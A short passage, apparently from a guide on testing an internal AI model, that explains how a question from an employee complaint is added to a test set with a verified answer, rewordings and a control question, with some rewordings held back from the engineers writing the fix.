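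Finally, the question goes into the test set with a verified answer, several rewordings and an ordinary question that the assistant should still answer. The engineers who write the fix should see only some of the rewordings until they finish, because a fix can work for the exact wording in the complaint and fail when another employee words the question differently.
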